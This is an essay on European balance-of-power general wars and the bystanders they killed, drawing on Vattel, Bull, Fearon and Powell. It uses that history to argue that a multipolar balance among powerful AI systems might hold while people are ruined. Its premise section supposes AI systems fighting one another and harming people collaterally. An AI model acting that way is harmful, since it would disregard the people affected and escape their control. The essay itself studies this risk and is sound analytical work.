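# Wars fought to restore the balance of power and what they did to people outside the contest

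## Balance of power, general war and bystander: the terms and the argument

The balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no one power can dictate to all the others. Historians and theorists of international relations apply the idea mostly to Europe since about 1500, where a handful of strong states watched one another, made and broke alliances, and several times fought very large wars when one of them seemed close to dominating the rest. The powers usually said to have grown too strong are the Habsburg dynasty, France under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon, and Germany in the twentieth century. In the usual account, each attempt at domination failed and several independent powers survived. Meanwhile, a great many people who had no part in the quarrel died of violence, hunger and disease.

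### The balance and the powers in it

The classic definition of the balance of power comes from the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. In *Of War*, Vattel (1758) described Europe's political equilibrium as an arrangement such that "no one potentate be able absolutely to predominate, and prescribe laws to the others." This allows one power to be the strongest, so long as the rest can still combine to refuse its orders. Vattel thought that equal strength would be the surest safeguard, but also that nobody could bring it about without injustice and that trade, industry and military skill would soon undo it. He saw unequal powers in the Europe of his day: the house of Austria had long been the strongest, France had since taken its place, and the weaker states joined whichever side was weaker.

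"Balance of power" can mean a state of affairs or a policy, the deliberate effort to bring that state about or keep it, and the two meanings are easily confused. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, cite an older definition of the balance as a "just equilibrium" and complain that the phrase mixes description with approval. Either the state of affairs or the policy can exist without the other. If three rulers each try to conquer the other two and all three fail, a balance exists that none of them wanted. A government may also spend decades building coalitions against a rising neighbour and still lose, leaving no balance despite the policy. Vattel admired England for following the policy, provided that it kept to lawful means, and his praise would have made sense even if the policy had failed. In what follows, "balance of power" means the state of affairs, and "balancing" means the policy.

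According to reading notes on the Saass22 Wiki, the theorist Hedley Bull thought the main function of the balance of power was to preserve the system of states. He treated peace as a separate matter, and the definition does not mention it.

A great power is an actor strong enough that the others must take it into account when they assess the balance of power. To build a dataset, Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, defined a great power as a state that has high military capability relative to other states, can use or threaten force beyond its own borders, plays a large part in international politics, and is regarded as a great power by other states. The last criterion matters, though it may look circular, because a balance depends partly on which states governments consider important. Governments did not consider Poland very important. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took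 part of it, partly so that none of the three would gain on the other two, and a balance of power could survive the partition intact.

Hegemony is the position of one power that can dictate to the rest, which a balance of power rules out. Some writers use the word more loosely. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, calls Sparta the hegemon of the Greek world before its great war with Athens, although Sparta could hardly give Athens orders. In the strict sense, Sparta was the leading power and Greece had no hegemon. The distinction matters because the lead may pass from one state to another through war without any state having been able to dictate to the rest.

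### General war

Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, finds that wars between great powers occurred about once a decade on average over the past five centuries. They became much less frequent over time, with three in the twentieth century and arguably none since the Second World War. Most great power wars were not general wars. Levy's dataset includes any war with at least one great power on each side and an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so a war between two powers over a province could qualify.

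A war is general only if it draws in most of the great powers and puts the leading position in the system at stake. In *Old Wars Future Wars*, Nye classifies general wars by size. He counts ten since the modern state system took shape some four centuries ago, each involving a majority of the major powers and a high level of battle deaths, though he notes that historians disagree on the exact list. Gilpin classifies them by stakes and lists only three in the modern world: the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War. He separates these from ordinary wars, which he thinks mostly grow out of distrust and escalation. Britain and France fought on and off for most of the eighteenth century within a working balance of power, and Gilpin treats those conflicts as limited wars that led up to the general war after 1792.

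Saying that hegemony is "at stake" in a war is a weaker claim than saying that a state "aimed at" it. Gilpin takes his definition from the French sociologist Raymond Aron, for whom a war of hegemony is one in which somebody's victory would bring hegemony, whether or not anybody sought it. A government can therefore enter a general war without intending to, over a border dispute or the assassination of an archduke, if an outright victory by one side would result in hegemony.

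Gilpin adds that because so much depends on the outcome, the means are usually unlimited and the war becomes a collision of whole societies, which bears directly on people outside the contest. His definition does not require the war to restore a balance. Sparta and Athens fought the original example of a general war, exhausted each other, and left Greece open to conquest by Macedon. Whether general wars restore balances is therefore a historical question that the definition does not settle.

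### Who counts as a bystander

A bystander is a person or population harmed by a war despite having no say in starting it and no weight in the balance that the powers are fighting over. There are three kinds of bystander.

- People who live where the armies fight. Their misfortune is geographical: the armies march through their fields, eat their grain and bring their diseases.
- Peoples of neutral or occupied countries. Their government tried to stay out, or lost early, and a belligerent then blockades them, taxes them or quarters troops on them.
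- Colonial subjects whose rulers take them into a war without asking. In September 1939 the British viceroy declared India to be at war without consulting any Indian politician.

The kinds of bystander overlap. A Belgian villager in the autumn of 1914, for example, lived in a country that had been neutral, was now largely occupied, and had armies fighting across it.

"No say" and "no weight" are separate tests, and the conscript shows why both are needed. He has no say in the war. Vattel held that it is really the sovereign who makes war and that the troops are only instruments, who "execute his will and not their own"; the sovereign may enlist whom he pleases, though he ought to prefer volunteers. But the conscript does have weight, because the enemy's general staff counts him when it estimates the strength it has to beat. He is therefore not a bystander to the contest, though he may be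 a victim of the war and his government may have wronged him badly.

Colonial recruits are harder to classify. An Indian or Senegalese soldier adds to an empire's strength just as a conscript from London or Lyon does, so neither is a bystander if the test is whether someone adds to a power's strength. The population the colonial soldier comes from is still a bystander, because it had no say among the powers and the empire could use the strength it supplied without asking. It is sensible to treat the colony's civilians as bystanders and the recruit as a borderline case. Anyone who gives a total for colonial deaths should state whether it includes soldiers and porters.

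Some civilians in a belligerent capital, such as London in 1940 or Berlin in 1943, are bystanders and others are not. An adult who once voted for the government and now works in an aircraft factory has a little say in the war and adds a little to her country's strength, so she is in a thin sense a party to it. Her six-year-old has no say and adds nothing, and so is a bystander. (Vattel's list of those exempt from bearing arms, which covers old men, women and children, draws a similar line, but it is based on fitness to fight, which is no longer a good guide to who adds to a country's strength.) "Bystander" describes a person's relation to the contest, and a civilian who falls outside the term keeps every protection that civilians have, including any against bombing. The home populations of the great powers are the wrong place to start testing claims about people outside the contest, because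 a critic can always reply that these populations were in it.

The last hard case is genocide by a government during a general war, such as Germany's murder of the Jews in the Second World War. By both tests the victims were bystanders to the contest among the powers, since they had no say in starting it and no weight in the balance. But their deaths were not collateral harm, which is harm to people who are not the target, even if it is foreseen. A general who shells a fortress knowing that the shells will also kill the families next door causes collateral harm, while a regime that rounds up families in order to kill them is targeting them. Victims of genocide are therefore bystanders to the struggle among the powers but targets of the killers' own project. War may have given the killers cover and brought more victims within their reach, and an account should include that, but it would misdescribe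 the killings if it treated them as a side effect of restoring the balance.

Whether starvation is collateral harm or deliberate targeting depends on the army's intent. Peasants who starve because an army stripped their district of grain to feed itself are collateral victims, but they are targets if the army burned the grain to starve them.

### Counting the dead

A direct death is one caused by violence in the war. An indirect death is one from hunger, disease or exposure that the war brought about. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected without the war.

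Suppose that a town can expect 100 deaths in an ordinary year. An army besieges it, and that year 400 people die. The excess is 300. Suppose also that soldiers killed 40 of the dead when they broke in. Those are the direct deaths. The other 360 died in their beds or in the street, of typhus, cold, hunger, old age and everything else, and about 100 of them would have died anyway. That leaves roughly 260 indirect deaths. (Only roughly, because a few of the 40 might have been among the year's ordinary dead if the soldiers had never come.)

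A historian can count the 400 deaths in the parish register but has to estimate the 100 that would have occurred without the war. Most disputes about the toll of old wars are about that estimate. If the harvest had failed across the whole region for reasons unrelated to the war, the expected figure might be 150, and the excess would fall to 250. If a quarter of the townspeople fled before the siege, the register covers fewer people, so the expected figure should be lower. The register also omits anyone who fled and died on the road.

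Most of the standard figures for the size of wars leave all this out because their compilers were measuring something else. Levy's dataset measures a war's severity by its battle-connected deaths. *War and the Long Peace* quotes the definition of an international war used by the Correlates of War project, a long-running catalogue of wars, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths of military personnel. Under that rule, a compiler would count none of the town's 400 dead. The rule is reasonable for a study of how states fight, and it has the advantage that armies keep records. But a ranking of wars by battle deaths shows very little about what they did to bystanders, since two wars with the same number of dead soldiers could differ by millions in other deaths.

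### The argument in five premises

AI researchers call a future in which several powerful AI systems exist and none controls the rest a multipolar outcome. One hope is that the systems would hold one another in check, as the powers of Europe did, and that people would be safe as a result. This report draws on the history of balance-of-power wars to argue against the idea that such checks would keep people safe.

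1. General war restores a badly upset balance of power.
2. Such wars leave a system of several powers standing.
3. Such wars kill many bystanders.
4. AI systems that balance one another would sometimes fight too.
5. Those fights would hurt people as general wars hurt bystanders.

Conclusion: a balance among AI systems could hold while people are ruined.

The first three premises are claims about the past, and evidence about particular wars can count for or against each of them. Premises 1 and 2 can fail separately. A coalition might defeat the state that grew too strong, only for the coalition's own largest member to dictate to everyone. Or several powers might remain without a general war because the challenger ran out of money or its ruler died.

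Premise 4 is a forecast about how AI systems would deal with one another. Premise 5 is an analogy that depends heavily on the definition of a bystander. It puts people in the position of the villagers and the colonial subjects, with no say in whether the fighting starts and no power that counts in the balance. If people still owned and directed the systems, they would be more like the citizens of a belligerent power, and the comparison would have to change.

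The argument is about collateral harm, like that done by the men who ate the villagers' grain, most of whom had nothing against the villagers. It does not require any AI system to aim to kill people, or every system to be badly made. Premise 5 leaves open whether some of the systems in the fight are aligned, meaning that their aims fit the interests of people.

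## Why a balance of power can survive while peace fails

Many theorists of the balance of power thought it served a purpose other than keeping the peace, so premise 1, that general war restores a badly upset balance, is not a contradiction. It can sound like one because people have often recommended the balance as a way to keep the peace.

According to notes on the Saass22 Wiki about *The Balance of Power and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) thought that the balance kept the system of states from turning into a world empire and protected weaker states in some regions from absorption by their neighbours. He also thought it created the conditions in which diplomacy, international law, management by the great powers and war could operate. He included war because he regarded it as an institution of international society, a settled practice with recognised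 uses. Preserving the balance may require war when nothing else will check a state that is about to dominate. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, points out that in Bull's analysis the balance also depends on the other institutions.

The historian Edward Gulick reached a similar view from the writings and conduct of European statesmen. In his 1955 book on Europe's classical balance of power, he described the survival of independent states as the policy's aim and war as one of its instruments, along with alliances and territorial compensation. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, thought that preventive war grew naturally out of the balance, however much the public abhorred such wars. A statesman could want both peace and a balance, but Bull, Gulick and Morgenthau were describing what he would do when he could not have both.

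Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* argues that war recurs because states live under anarchy, with no authority above them to enforce the law. Each state must look after its own safety, and the weapons that reassure one government alarm others. A state of war can therefore exist even if every government wants only to be safe. Waltz concedes that this explains why wars recur, but not why any particular war broke out.

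### Three powers in numbers

In a 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose turned the difference between preserving states and preserving peace into two formal definitions. A system has system stability when no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, an article on simulating such systems, restates the definitions from a single state's point of view. Under system stability, each state can guarantee its own survival. Under resource stability, it can also guarantee that it will keep what it has. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook assume that each state holds some amount of a single divisible resource. Each state wants more of this resource, and the amount it holds measures its ability to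 overcome enemies.

Suppose that power A has 120 units of strength, B has 100 and C has 80, and that the stronger side always wins. Any two of them can beat the third, so none can dictate to the others. A and B could attack C together, but they would have trouble dividing it. With C gone, whichever of them held more than 150, half of the total, could conquer the other. To prevent that, A would have to take exactly 30 of C's 80 units and B exactly 50. It would be rash for B to rely on such an exact split, so it does better to keep C alive as a possible ally.

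C can survive and still lose land. A and B could each take 25 from C, leaving A with 145, B with 125 and C with 30. B and C together would still outweigh A, by 155 to 145, so the balance of power would hold and all three states would still exist. But there would have been a war, and C would have lost nearly two thirds of its holdings. This outcome is compatible with system stability but not with resource stability.

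If A grows until it holds 160, against 80 for B and 60 for C, it can beat the other two together. B and C needed to fight earlier, perhaps when A held 140 and they held 90 and 70. If they had won then and taken 20 each from A, the holdings would have been 100, 110 and 90, and any two could again have beaten the third. As in premise 1, war restores the balance only if the coalition fights in time, here before A passes 150, so governments that wait for proof of A's intentions may act too late.

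Populations appear in this arithmetic only as sources of taxes, grain and recruits for their rulers. If the war that produced 100, 110 and 90 also spread a plague that cut every holding by a tenth, the figures would become 90, 99 and 81, and the powers' relative strength would not change. A famine in a country outside the system would not change any of the figures. A theory about whether states survive can reasonably leave out deaths, but a system can then count as "stable" after almost any number of them, provided that the powers lose strength in roughly equal proportion.

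### Why resistance comes late, or spreads too far

In principle, the threat of a coalition should make the war unnecessary. *System stability and the balance of power*, a chapter of the 1989 book, opens with the political scientist Quincy Wright's description of a balance as a system that keeps every state convinced that aggression would meet an invincible combination of the others. But that coalition may not form when a state needs it.

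*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes two ways in which balancing goes wrong when there are several powers. One is buck-passing, in which each government leaves resistance to somebody else. Suppose B and C could hold A at 140 by spending 20 on arms between them. Each would rather the other spent it, and while they wait, A grows and holding it requires more spending. A government may also hope to gain on its rivals while they exhaust one another. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was the time for Britain to take the lead. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and Russia would check each other or fight to the finish.

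Buck-passing lets a challenger grow until only a very large war can stop it. The opposite failure is chain-ganging, in which a power follows a reckless ally into war because it needs that ally, and a local quarrel becomes a general war. If the allies are roughly equal in strength, none of them can restrain another by threatening to stay out. Waltz thinks that in a crisis the weaker or more adventurous partner is likely to set policy for its whole side. His example is 1914, when Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary, whose collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

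Waltz used both failures as evidence that a world of many powers is less stable than a world of two, where each knows whom to watch and neither depends on allies for survival. Christensen and Snyder objected that a theory which can account for any policy and its opposite explains neither. They added beliefs about military technology to the theory. If governments think attack has the advantage, they expect a quick war in which an ally could collapse before help arrives, so they back it unconditionally, as before 1914. If they think defence has the advantage, they expect the ally to hold and the fighting to bring heavy losses, so they leave the fighting to the ally, as in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder add that governments misjudged the technology both times, partly because of relations between soldiers and civilians and partly because of lessons from earlier experience. The account is plausible,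 but Christensen and Snyder built it to explain these two cases, so the cases are a weak test of it.

### The bargain that war destroys

Late or excessive balancing helps explain why a war becomes large, but not why powers fight at all when they could agree to the likely result and avoid the losses of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) made this the central puzzle in the study of war.

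Suppose two powers dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to each of them. Each does better with any share above 40, so both prefer a split that gives the first power between 40 and 60. In Fearon's notation, if the first power wins with probability p and the two sides lose a and b by fighting, measured as fractions of the prize, this bargaining range runs from p − a to p + b, so its width is a + b.

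His argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides disagree about it. The second is that leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share of the same average value. The third is that the powers can divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. He considers all three fairly undemanding, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception to the second.

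If bystanders would also lose 200 in the war, it would destroy 220 in all to settle who gets a prize of 100. But the range of settlements both powers would accept still runs from 40 to 60, because it depends only on the powers' own losses. The bystanders' losses give the powers no extra reason to settle. If each power felt even a tenth of those losses as its own, its total loss from war would rise from 10 to 30, and the range would widen to between 20 and 80.

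The same thing can happen inside a state. If a ruler feels only a tenth of his country's losses in a war, the range of settlements that he and a similar rival would both prefer to war shrinks to between 49 and 51. Fearon thinks leaders who escape the losses of war are a very important cause of it, but he sets them aside to ask whether war could occur between states whose leaders do count their own side's losses. The bystanders in the example lose 200 even when leaders count those losses.

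Since a range exists, however narrow, something must stop the powers from agreeing on a split inside it or keeping to one. Fearon's first explanation is private information. If each side privately puts its chance of winning at 65%, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. With these costs, agreement is impossible when the two estimates total 120% or more.

Each side has a motive to bluff about its strength or hide its plans, so the two cannot easily correct their estimates by sharing information. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe its announcements, and explaining the war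 plan might have ruined it. Fearon concedes that if hidden military strength often caused wars, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their estimates of their own chances because an adversary stood firm, and he knew of no clear case.

Better information can also bring a war closer. Powell (2006) observes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that by 1939 the British government had become more confident about what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to concede it. Lack of information alone cannot explain such a war.

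### Promises that a rising power cannot make

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. This explanation is the closest to the reasoning behind fighting for a balance of power.

Suppose the prize now yields 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all. The two powers are evenly matched this year, but next year one will decline, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 20%. Each side still loses 10 if they fight, and the winner takes the prize's whole yield from then on.

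- If the declining power fights now, it can expect half of 1,000, minus 10, which is 490.
- If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole 100.
- From next year, 900 remains. The rising power could then fight for an expected 80% of it, minus 10, which is 710, so it will accept no less than 710 in any settlement.
- That leaves at most 190 for the declining power, which makes 290 with the first year's 100.

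The declining power therefore fights, although both sides would do better with an even split of 500 each than with a war worth 490 to each. The rising power would gladly promise the even split today, but next year it could demand more, and the declining power would have to give way. Neither side has hidden anything or misjudged the odds. The declining power fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, and, as Fearon stresses, it does not have to fear an attack to do so.

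Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when the increase in what one side can secure by fighting exceeds what the two sides save by keeping the peace. In the example, the rising power's value for war goes from 490 now to 710 next year, an increase of 220, while peace saves only 20. Even a fall in the declining power's odds to just below about 42% by next year would be enough to cause a war. A large shift is dangerous only if it is also fast. If the odds slid from 50% to 20% in equal steps over the ten years, there would be no need to fight, because each year's concessions could make up for that year's decline.

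The bystanders' loss of 200 doesn't affect this calculation either, but if the two powers had to share that loss, the declining power would have no advantage in fighting now. Suppose each power bore half of it, whether the war came this year or next. Fighting now would be worth 390 to the declining power. The rising power's value for war next year would fall to 610, so waiting could also be worth as much as 390 to the declining power.

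A first-strike advantage can produce the same kind of failure. In the original dispute over a prize of 100, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each side can expect 55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both sides at least 55. Fearon doubts that this often causes a war by itself, since the governments of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

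Powell also describes a way war can start without any shift in power. In the earlier example, if the odds stay even for all ten years, an even split gives each side 500. But if each side must also spend more than 1 a year on forces to deter the other, peace is worth less than the 490 it could expect from a war that permanently removed the threat. States that must stay armed permanently to maintain a balance of power can therefore have a reason to go to war to end it.

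The three-power example also contains a commitment problem. When A holds 140 and is on its way to 160, B and C might let it grow if A could bind itself never to use the extra strength. It can't, so they have a reason to fight while they still outweigh it. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, and that a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. But he finds it hard to argue that the preventive motive alone produced the war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article, argues that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads, because Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not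 sufficient.

A rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving away some of its new strength or letting its rivals grow too, so that they have less reason to attack. Fearon, citing Gulick, interprets the old practice of compensation in this way. When one state gained territory, the others expected gains of their own. This could prevent a war among the great powers, but they often compensated one another with third parties' land, as in the partition of Poland in 1772, so bystanders can lose from a peaceful settlement too.

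### Does equality of power keep the peace?

Some theorists think a balance of power helps keep the peace, because no government can count on winning a war when power is evenly distributed. Arnold Wolfers argued that a balance which restrains every nation may be safer in the long run than hegemony, even by a nation that seems peace-loving. John Mearsheimer thought that worlds with two great powers and worlds with many were both more peaceful when the strongest states were closest to equal.

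Others think peace is more likely when one side is clearly stronger than when power is balanced. A. F. K. Organski argued that the stronger side can then get what it wants without fighting, and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and that it is harder to disagree when one is obviously stronger.

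Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, found that statistical studies disagreed. Some found peace more likely when power was equal, and others when one side was preponderant. One study supported equality for the nineteenth century and preponderance for the twentieth, and others found no significant relation. Powell also noted that each school had identified one of two opposing effects. As one state grows stronger, its rival becomes more likely to accept any given demand, as Organski argued, but the stronger state also demands more, which is the other school's concern.

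To weigh the two effects, Powell built a model in which two states take turns proposing a division of territory and either can attack. Each knows the odds of victory but not how harmful the other would find a war. A state content with the existing division has to guess how much territory it must offer to keep a discontented rival from attacking. A larger offer makes war less likely but means giving up more territory if the rival accepts, so the contented state often offers too little to rule out war.

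The probability of war in this model depends on the gap between the distribution of power and the existing division of benefits. If d is the difference between one state's chance of winning and its current share of the territory, the probability of war in the version that Powell works out in full is d − d² until d reaches one half, and one quarter beyond that. Two equally strong states with equal shares have no reason to fight. If they are equally strong but one holds 80% of the territory, d is 0.3 and the probability of war is 21%. If the state with 80% of the territory also has an 80% chance of winning, the probability is zero, even though the two states are very unequal.

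Neither equality nor superiority keeps the peace by itself. Peace depends on whether either state, the stronger or the weaker, could expect to do better by force than under the existing settlement. This may also explain why the statistics conflict, since the studies generally did not control for who already held what. The exact percentages depend on Powell's assumptions about the losses from war, but the finding that war is least likely when benefits match power holds under a much wider range of assumptions.

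As Powell acknowledges, the model has only two states and their strength never changes, so it cannot directly represent a coalition or a rising power. It does suggest why growth is dangerous whichever way it moves the balance. Armies and economies can change within a few years, but borders and treaties tend to stay as the last war left them, so a power that gains strength quickly will soon hold less than it could expect to take by force.

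## Which general wars restored a balance, and whether they were fought for it

Premise 1 requires general wars that restored a balance, and premise 2 requires that several powers survived them. Which wars to test depends on whose list one uses, and scholars differ on what to call these wars. Emeklier and Emeklier (2024), in *Envisioning Systemic Transition Period Wars through the Thirty Years' War*, found six terms in use, including hegemonic, global, general and systemic war. They also found broad agreement on five cases: the Thirty Years' War, the wars against Louis XIV, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. But the agreement is looser than they suggest, because two of the best-known lists omit the Thirty Years' War.

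### What the lists count

Levy counts a war as general if a decisive victory could have made one state dominant or overthrown a state that already led the system. The leading power and at least half of the other great powers must also have taken part, and battle deaths must have exceeded 1,000 per million Europeans. Ten wars since 1585 meet these criteria.

Levy's ten general wars include Louis XIV's Dutch War but not the Korean War, because victory in Korea would not have put anyone in charge of the system. Size does not explain the difference. In Levy's data, which Goldstein reprints in *Data Analysis 3*, four of the six great powers of 1950 fought in Korea, and the war killed more soldiers per million Europeans than the Dutch War did.

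The historian Arnold Toynbee saw a cycle of about a century, in which a general war led to a breathing space, a round of "supplementary" wars and then a general peace. The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson also described a cycle of about a century, but focused on the oceans. In their account, a global war decides which state will keep order in world politics for the next few generations, and the winners so far have been Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States. Rasler and Thompson connect such wars to long-distance commerce and the most advanced industries. Gilpin, as noted earlier, identifies them by their stakes.

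| War | Levy | Toynbee | Modelski and Thompson | Gilpin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wars against Louis XIV, 1672–1713 | Yes, as three wars | Yes | From 1688 | No |
| French Revolution and Napoleon, 1792–1815 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First World War | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second World War | Yes | As a supplementary war | As one war with the First | As one war with the First |

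The political scientist Joshua Goldstein, in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, traces the dispute over the Thirty Years' War to the difference between land and sea. Modelski holds that the Dutch had already won the contest that mattered by 1609, when Spain agreed to a truce with them. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein looked for very destructive land wars involving almost all the major military powers, and counted 1618 to 1648 as one of only three world wars. Goldstein prefers Wallerstein's dates, partly because they fit the shifts in economic leadership. Nye also includes the Thirty Years' War in the minimum set of general wars that most historians would accept.

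The lists also differ over what a general war produces. Levy's "leading power" is the state that threatens to dominate the Continent, such as France or Germany, while Modelski's "world leader" is the head of the coalition that stops it. Levy can therefore see a restored balance after the same war that Modelski thinks produced a new leader, and both can be right. After 1815, for example, no state could dictate to the others on the Continent, but by Thompson's count Britain had more than half of the world's naval strength in every year from 1814 to 1834.

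### The Thirty Years' War

The Habsburgs, whose two branches ruled Spain and Austria and supplied the Holy Roman Emperor, might have dominated Europe. But the Thirty Years' War began as a conflict inside the Empire. Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Habsburg king in 1618, and the fighting spread through Germany as a quarrel over religion and how far an emperor could give orders to princes.

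Outside powers entered the war one at a time. By 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II had beaten the rebels and then Denmark, and had ordered Protestants to return church lands that some of them had held for decades. Sweden landed an army in 1630, and Catholic France began paying for it the next year. France went to war openly in 1635, after Spanish and Imperial troops had crushed the Swedes at Nördlingen. The cardinal who directed French policy had paid Lutherans to fight a Catholic emperor, so power probably mattered more to him than religion. In Levy's figures, 1.15 million of the great powers' 2.07 million battle deaths occurred in the phase that began in 1635.

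Andreas Osiander, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2001 that the Habsburgs were mostly defending what they had and that the Danish, Swedish and French crowns intervened for gain. The peace of 1648 partly supports him, since Sweden took land on the Baltic and North Sea coasts and France took Habsburg rights in Alsace. Spain was also poorly placed to dominate Europe. According to Goldstein, it declared bankruptcy six times between 1557 and 1647, and in 1640 both Catalonia and Portugal revolted. Spain might have failed even without a coalition against it, although fighting the coalition was a major reason it ran out of money.

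The peace that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 left several independent powers. The German princes could make their own alliances, Spain recognised Dutch independence, and all seven states that Levy counts as great powers in 1618 were still great powers in 1648. France and Spain kept fighting until 1659. Gilpin thinks that governments based their foreign policy on national interest and the balance of power for a century and a half after the settlement. His account suggests that the balance was more a result of the war than the reason for it.

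### The wars against Louis XIV

France under Louis XIV was the strongest state in Europe, and its neighbours fought it from 1672 to 1678, from 1688 to 1697 and from 1701 to 1713. The last war had the highest stakes because the childless king of Spain had left his whole empire to Louis's grandson. This meant that one family would rule both France and Spain, and that the same man might eventually inherit both.

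The case against a balancing motive comes from the diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder, whose 1994 article *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* started a dispute with political scientists. Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995), in *History vs. Neo-realism*, argued over what his examples proved. Several of the examples come from these wars. The Dutch negotiated with France for a share of the Spanish Netherlands. Austria cared more about expanding at the Ottomans' expense. England entered the war of 1688 for domestic reasons, and the war of 1701 for colonies and trade. Before that war William III, who ruled England and led the Dutch, twice agreed with Louis to divide the Spanish inheritance. (This last example cuts both ways, because dividing an inheritance so that nobody gets all of it is also a way to keep a balance.)

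The alliance treaty of 1701 supports part of Schroeder's argument. It promised compensation to the emperor and security to the Dutch, and it let the English and the Dutch keep whatever they could seize in the Spanish Indies. William and the Dutch had at first recognised the French prince as king of Spain. They turned to war after Louis sent troops into the Spanish Netherlands and won trading privileges for French merchants.

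The balancing motive shows more clearly at the end of the war. The allies were fighting to put an Austrian archduke on the Spanish throne. In 1711 his elder brother, the emperor, died, and the archduke inherited Austria. An allied victory would now have joined Spain to Austria, so Britain dropped the archduke and accepted the French candidate, provided that France and Spain never shared a king. But the British government was also tired of paying for the war, and had begun secret talks with France before the emperor's death gave it a strong argument for peace.

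The settlement that followed at Utrecht in 1713 was the most explicit about equilibrium. The treaty between Britain and Spain calls an equal balance of power the best foundation for a lasting peace. Philip V, the French prince, kept Spain and its colonies. Austria received most of Spain's other European lands, including what is now Belgium. Britain got Gibraltar, Minorca and a thirty-year contract to supply Spanish America with enslaved Africans, who had no part in the dispute over the Spanish throne.

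### The wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon

Napoleon came closer to hegemony in the strict sense than anyone else in modern European history. By 1810 France had annexed territory as far as Hamburg and Rome, his relatives held half a dozen thrones, and he could dictate which countries most of the Continent traded with.

The other powers resisted France with long interruptions. Prussia made peace in 1795 and stayed out for eleven years, and Spain changed sides in 1796. Russia allied itself with Napoleon in 1807, after losing to him, and used the alliance to take Finland from Sweden. Austria married an archduchess to him and later supplied a corps for his invasion of Russia. Political scientists call joining the stronger side "bandwagoning". Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that states often do it in the hope of spoils, which fits Russia in 1807 fairly well. Austria,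 Britain, Prussia and Russia did not all fight France at the same time until 1813.

In the earlier arithmetic, a coalition had to act before its rival held more than half of the total strength. The powers allied against Napoleon waited longer and still won. His strength in 1812 included Prussian and Austrian soldiers whose governments could withdraw them, and he lost most of his own army in Russia. A coalition can therefore recover from waiting too long if the dominant power depends on unwilling allies.

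The victors at Vienna in 1815 planned for a balance. They left France a great power with roughly its old borders, and surrounded it with a larger Dutch kingdom, Prussian provinces on the Rhine and a stronger Piedmont. A statistical committee counted the inhabitants of the available territories so that the powers could divide them accurately. When Russia and Prussia demanded most of Poland and all of Saxony, Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive alliance with France, which they had just defeated. Russia and Prussia then settled for less.

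Schroeder thought this balance did not explain why the Vienna settlement worked. In his view, the settlement rested on treaty rights that every power accepted, on restraint, and on the joint leadership of Britain and Russia, which were too strong and too remote for anyone to balance. Another historian, Enno Kraehe, replied that two such powers facing each other form a bipolar balance.

Levy's list of wars gives Schroeder some support. Great powers began seven wars against one another between the end of the Spanish succession war and 1792, and none between Waterloo and the Crimean War of 1853. Europe had a balance in both periods, so something else must account for much of the difference, whether restraint, exhaustion or fear of revolution. But this argument concerns why peace lasted, and it does not refute the claim that in 1815 no single power could dictate to the rest.

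### The two world wars

By Aron's test, Germany was the power that might have dominated Europe in 1914, whatever its government intended. A quick victory over France and Russia would have left no other state on the Continent able to refuse German demands.

Some members of the British cabinet supported war because they feared that outcome, and others because Germany had invaded Belgium. Few of the other belligerents were fighting for a balance. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, Russia would not let it, and Italy and Japan joined for territory. The United States entered the war in 1917 over submarine warfare, and President Wilson said the next year that the balance of power was a game "now forever discredited". All eight great powers on Levy's list took part.

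The coalition stopped Germany but did not restore a working balance. Goldstein writes that the war ended in exhaustion without settling which country would lead, as Russia withdrew into revolution and the United States into isolation. Germany lost territory and most of its army, but it still had more people and industry than France, and several small new states had replaced the two empires to its east. The balance depended on France, Britain and a treaty, and it lasted about twenty years.

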